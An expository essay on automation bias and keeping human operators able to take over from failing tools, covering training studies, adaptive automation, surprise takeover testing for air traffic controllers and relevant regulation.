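Seeing a tool fail affects people much more than being told that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with software that detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. They warned all the students that the software might fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults in training.

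All the students then worked with the software for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before missing the tenth. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Error | Only warned of failures | Had seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

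The difference at the first missed fault is large, but the groups were small, and the percentages correspond to about 8 people in 10 against 2 in 11. The difference disappeared at the second missed fault because the students who had only received a warning had by then seen a real failure. Training had taught the others the same lesson before the first missed fault. It also added to their routine work, since they called up about a third more readings per minute while the software reported no fault.

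But students who had seen the software miss faults checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when there were no warnings. An air traffic controller would therefore need to practise with both missing warnings and bad recommendations, because practising with one doesn't prepare her for the other.

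The abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, goes further, stating that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This seems too strong for errors of omission, given the students' first missed fault. The claim fits the false diagnosis better. A fifth of those who followed that diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to reject it, so training them to check more would not have helped.

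Both parts of the experiment took place on the same day, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a year in which the software never failed. A cautious employer would therefore repeat the training.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

People who look at the right evidence and still accept a wrong answer may be interpreting the evidence to fit that answer. One remedy is to withhold the software's recommendation until the operator has recorded her own answer. The controller would enter a turn for aircraft B before seeing what the tool suggests. If the two answers differ, she has a reason to find out why.

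Sketching a plan takes an operator more work than approving one. One pilot noticed a weakness in the storm forecast while sketching his own route, which illustrates the benefit, though he is only one person.

If planning a turn takes 30 seconds and an operator has 20 conflicts a shift, she spends ten minutes a shift on plans that the tool could have supplied. Asking for her judgement on one conflict in five would cut this to two minutes and still give her some practice. In an emergency, she may have no time to make her own plan first. Asking for her judgement also doesn't help when the tool misses a conflict, because without a recommendation nothing prompts her to plan.

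### Scheduled manual work

There is little evidence that regular work without the tool keeps skills from fading, though it is the obvious remedy. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies of automation that changes what it does during the work, found none that measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Only two tested how people did the work by hand afterwards. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

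Working some days without AI may not be enough to preserve operators' skills. The Polish endoscopists already did this, and if the software caused their decline in detection, the manual days did not prevent it. However, the hospitals had not planned those days as practice and gave the doctors no special feedback on what they missed.

It also matters which skills people practise, since the Boeing 747 pilots had more trouble with navigation than with hand-flying. If a controller speaks every instruction herself but lets software find the conflicts, she is practising the skill she is least likely to lose.

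Turning the tool off one shift in ten gives up a tenth of its benefit and removes a safeguard from real traffic. Turning it off only in quiet periods is safer but leaves out the difficult cases. A compromise would be to keep the tool running but hide its warnings until, say, three minutes before two aircraft would come too close. The controller would have to look for conflicts herself, though she might look less hard if she counts on the late warning. Practicing in a simulator avoids the risk to traffic but takes controllers away from their work.

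### Automation that changes with the operator

The same controller can be overloaded at noon and bored at three, but a fixed division of tasks between person and machine doesn't adjust to this change. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between them during the work, according to some trigger. With adaptable automation, the operator decides when to shift them.

Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, sort triggers by their source of information. Some depend only on circumstances, such as the time since the shift began. Others use the operator's behaviour, such as slower responses, or signals from the operator's body. The case for automatic triggers is that people judge their own mental state poorly, so a tired controller may not ask for help.

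Johnson reports that adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations compared with fixed automation or manual work. Safety improved by about 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55. These figures are encouraging, but the paper gives them only as approximations. The safety figure also combines awareness scores with recovery from failures, and people can improve on just one of these.

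Some systems have improved performance while reducing awareness. In an experiment described by Hinss and colleagues, participants directed an agent while software proposed a path for it. They performed better than when they chose the path themselves, but knew less about the situation. Letting operators decide when to hand tasks to the automation doesn't reliably solve this. In the second experiment by Oxstrand and colleagues, people who could delegate tasks as they liked outperformed the group with an intermediate level of automation in normal operation, but were no more aware of the situation and no better at handling faults.

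A gentler approach adapts only what the screen emphasises, without reallocating tasks. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missiles threatening a convoy. An eye tracker recorded where they looked on the main map. If they did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the software displayed a message or made the relevant area change colour or blink.

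Everyone completed one mission with these cues and one without, in varying order. The score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Overall, scores were higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but people improved only if they had the cues in their second mission. Those who had them in the first scored about the same in both.

Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues mainly help people who already know the task. A simpler possibility is that the cues help everyone equally and people also improve with practice. Suppose the cues and one mission's practice each add 10 points to a starting score of 50. People who use the cues only in the second mission would go from 50 to 70, while people who use them only in the first would score 60 both times. The results show this pattern. An experiment that gives each person only one condition, as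 Jei and colleagues propose, would help to show which explanation is right.

The cues did not significantly change how quickly people made their first decision after an interruption. Two of the 16 comparisons of eye movements and pupil size were significant, both for the display of the convoy's health. People looked at that display for less time with the cues, perhaps because the convoy was in less trouble. The abstract links longer and more frequent fixations to worse performance, but the results section reports no such correlation.

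In interviews, 88 per cent of participants said they had not noticed the cues. The cues were therefore unobtrusive, but most people would also not have noticed if the cues had stopped working. The experiment suggests that attention cues help routine performance, but it does not show how they affect operators' ability to take over, because the researchers never made the cues fail and did not measure awareness.

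### Why triggers based on the operator's state are fragile

The drone mission software only had to track where someone was looking. A system that shifts tasks when an operator loses awareness has to infer what the operator understands, and researchers don't agree on which signals indicate that.

Sekkati, Lam and colleagues report in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (2026) that eye movements, including fixation patterns, have the most reliable links with direct tests of awareness. Evidence from brain activity is promising but limited, and evidence from heart rate and skin conductance is mixed. Yet in the augmented-reality study *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), people with better awareness moved their eyes faster and further between fixations, while the link between awareness and fixation length was not robust. Slower eye movements are also a sign of fatigue, according to Hinss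 and colleagues, so a trigger based on them could respond to a controller who is tired but fully aware of her traffic.

Even accurate eye tracking may measure only perception (level 1). *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews, treats it as useful mainly for that level. A controller can look straight at B's label without realising that B will conflict with A.

Sensors can also give conflicting readings of an operator's state. In the nuclear simulations that Watkins and colleagues describe, watching a gauge for changes produced the highest blood oxygen in the front of the brain, a sign of hard mental work, but brain waves and heart rate during the same task suggested low arousal. Software might therefore take work away from the operator if it relied on blood oxygen, but give her more if it relied on brain waves. The researchers point out that keeping watch can be both demanding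 and dulling, which would explain the conflict, but a trigger can still produce only one response.

The problem is worse when loss of awareness is rare, because false alarms can then outnumber correct activations. Suppose a controller has lost awareness in 50 of every 1,000 minutes, and a trigger detects 80 per cent of those minutes but also fires in 10 per cent of the others. It fires in 40 minutes when she needs help and 95 when she doesn't, so about 30 per cent of its activations are correct. If in a new sector it detects only half of the minutes when she needs help and fires in 20 per cent of the others, that figure falls to about 12 per cent. Each unnecessary shift changes who is doing what, and she has to keep track of that change.

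Johnson nevertheless found the largest gains with triggers based on the operator's state and the smallest with triggers based on performance. These triggers may work well in the tasks researchers tuned them for, but a designer should test them on new people doing the new task before using them elsewhere. When the signal is uncertain, highlighting a neglected part of the screen is also safer than changing who controls the aircraft.

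### Handing over in stages

When software can detect that it is about to stop working, it can help the operator rebuild her understanding of the situation before she needs it. Suppose the conflict tool detects that its data feed is deteriorating and will be useless in four minutes. It could list the open conflicts in order of urgency, pass them to the controller one at a time, and keep monitoring each one until she has confirmed it.

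If the controller needs 40 seconds to understand each pair of aircraft and take it over, she can take over five pairs in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, which is within the warning time. Seven pairs would take 4 minutes and 40 seconds, which is too long. A fixed warning time that works in light traffic could therefore fail in heavy traffic, when she most needs it. Earlier warnings would give her more time, but more of them would be unnecessary.

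Studies of simpler tasks support parts of this design. Hinss and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people responded faster after switching tasks if they had time to prepare, but the total time, including preparation, was no shorter. Preparation therefore helps only if the warning comes early enough. They also describe drone operators who recovered their awareness after an interruption better with a replay of what they had missed, or a timeline of marked events, than with no aid, and the timeline worked slightly better than the replay. A controller taking over might also benefit from seeing what has changed in the last few minutes.

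None of this helps with a silent failure such as B's unrecorded detour.

### Testing a takeover from start to finish

To find out whether its operators would cope with a silent failure, an organisation has to cause one. Suppose an air traffic service wants to replace its conflict detection tool with one that also recommends turns.

It first lists what a controller must know to work without the new tool: which aircraft are converging, which will cross first, how close they will pass and when, and whether each is on the route the software has for it. It also defines success in advance. The controller has 4 minutes and 53 seconds before aircraft A and B are too close, so a safe instruction within three minutes would leave nearly two for the pilot to respond and the aircraft to turn.

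Twenty working controllers then use the new tool for several weeks while another 20 keep the old one. The trial lasts weeks because an hour gives people little time to become dependent on a tool. Testers then freeze some routine simulated traffic and ask about the items on the list. The new group might resolve conflicts 15 seconds sooner, but with only 13 of its 20 members able to tell which pair of aircraft will come too close, compared with 17 in the old group. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but it would give the testers a specific problem to investigate.

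On another day, so that the questions don't put anyone on guard, they make the tool fail without warning.

| Failure | What the testers do | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn support | Blank the tool's display | Search all the traffic herself |
| Silent miss | Leave B's detour out of the software | Find A and B with no warning |
| Wrong advice | Give the software a speed of 540 knots for B, so that it recommends delaying A | Reject the advice and delay B instead |

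The order of the failures matters. The error rate of students who had only received a warning fell from 80 to 22 per cent after a single missed fault, so a controller's response to the first failure she encounters is the best evidence of how she would respond in real work. Testers should make the silent miss everyone's first failure because it gives the least warning. They can run the other failures later, but the controllers will by then be more suspicious than usual.

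The experimenters record when each controller first acts on or mentions aircraft A and B, when she gives an instruction that solves the problem, and how close the aircraft come. They measure response times from the moment a working tool would have warned her. They must count controllers who never notice the problem as failures rather than leave them out of the average recovery time. Some pairs of aircraft should pass close but safely, to identify controllers who succeed only by intervening in everything.

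Suppose all 20 controllers with the new tool find the conflict, the slowest within 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and every pair stays at least 5 miles apart. This looks like a perfect result. But if controllers miss such failures with probability p, the chance that 20 controllers in a row miss none is:

(1 − p)²⁰

The highest miss rate that the test can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

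p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Twenty successes are therefore compatible with a miss rate of about 14 per cent. The service would need 59 controllers with no misses to rule out a rate above 5 per cent, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1 per cent.

How much a 14 per cent miss rate matters depends on how often the tool fails. If the tool misses one conflict in 1,000 and the controller misses 13.9 per cent of those, both miss about one conflict in 7,200. At 20 conflicts a shift, that is once in 360 shifts, so a centre with 50 such shifts a day could have an undetected conflict about once a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the test hasn't shown this.

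Few organisations can run a surprise test on 299 controllers, but they can repeat it on a smaller scale in heavier traffic, where the weaker projection scores might begin to matter. They can also keep a separate collision alert that doesn't use the same route data as the tool. They should keep testing once the tool is in service, because months of reliable operation may change how people use it.

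### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. It does not prescribe a test of whether those people understand the situation when the system fails, so a provider could supply clear instructions and a stop button without running a trial like the one above.

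These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers human-AI teaming. Its objectives for designers include strengthening the user's own situation awareness and supporting shared awareness between user and system. Assessing a design against these objectives means considering what users understand, which a staffing rule would not require. But the guidance is not binding, and it sets no maximum rate of missed failures.

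The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to asking for evidence from operators. Its staff review control-room designs using a guidance document, NUREG-0711. Watkins and colleagues quote its aim that a design should "support personnel in maintaining vigilance over plant operations" while keeping workload acceptable. The document also calls for applicants to validate the design with crews in a simulator, using scenarios that include failed instruments and automation, and to measure situation awareness as well as performance. The quality of that evidence depends on how many crews take part and whether the failures surprise them.

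An experiment by Watkins and colleagues gives reviewers another reason to look beyond workload. The 31 novices rated their workload at only about 17 out of 100, but were right only about 60 per cent of the time on a second task, monitoring gauges. An applicant therefore can't show that operators keep watch just by showing that they have plenty of spare capacity.

### When no human is fast enough

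Some failures leave too little time for any of these remedies to work. Better training might have saved a fraction of a second for the drivers whose automation failed two seconds before a bend, but it couldn't have made their takeovers reliable.

One objection to relying on operators to take over is that the system should instead bring itself to a safe state, in which nobody comes to harm if no one acts for a while. A car can slow down and stop, and a reactor can shut itself down. The objection is right when people have less time than they need to notice, understand and act, because a human can't serve as the safeguard in that case.

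But a safe state isn't always available. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates another danger. The system also has to detect that something is wrong, which the conflict tool can't do while it has B's old route.

Automatically putting a system into a safe state may also only delay the point when operators have to take over. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel still needed cooling. The operators then misread the state of the plant. Hinss and colleagues note that a flood of alarms and a badly designed interface hampered their efforts to limit the damage. The automatic shutdown was faster than any human reaction and gave the operators more time, but they still had to understand the plant to use that time.
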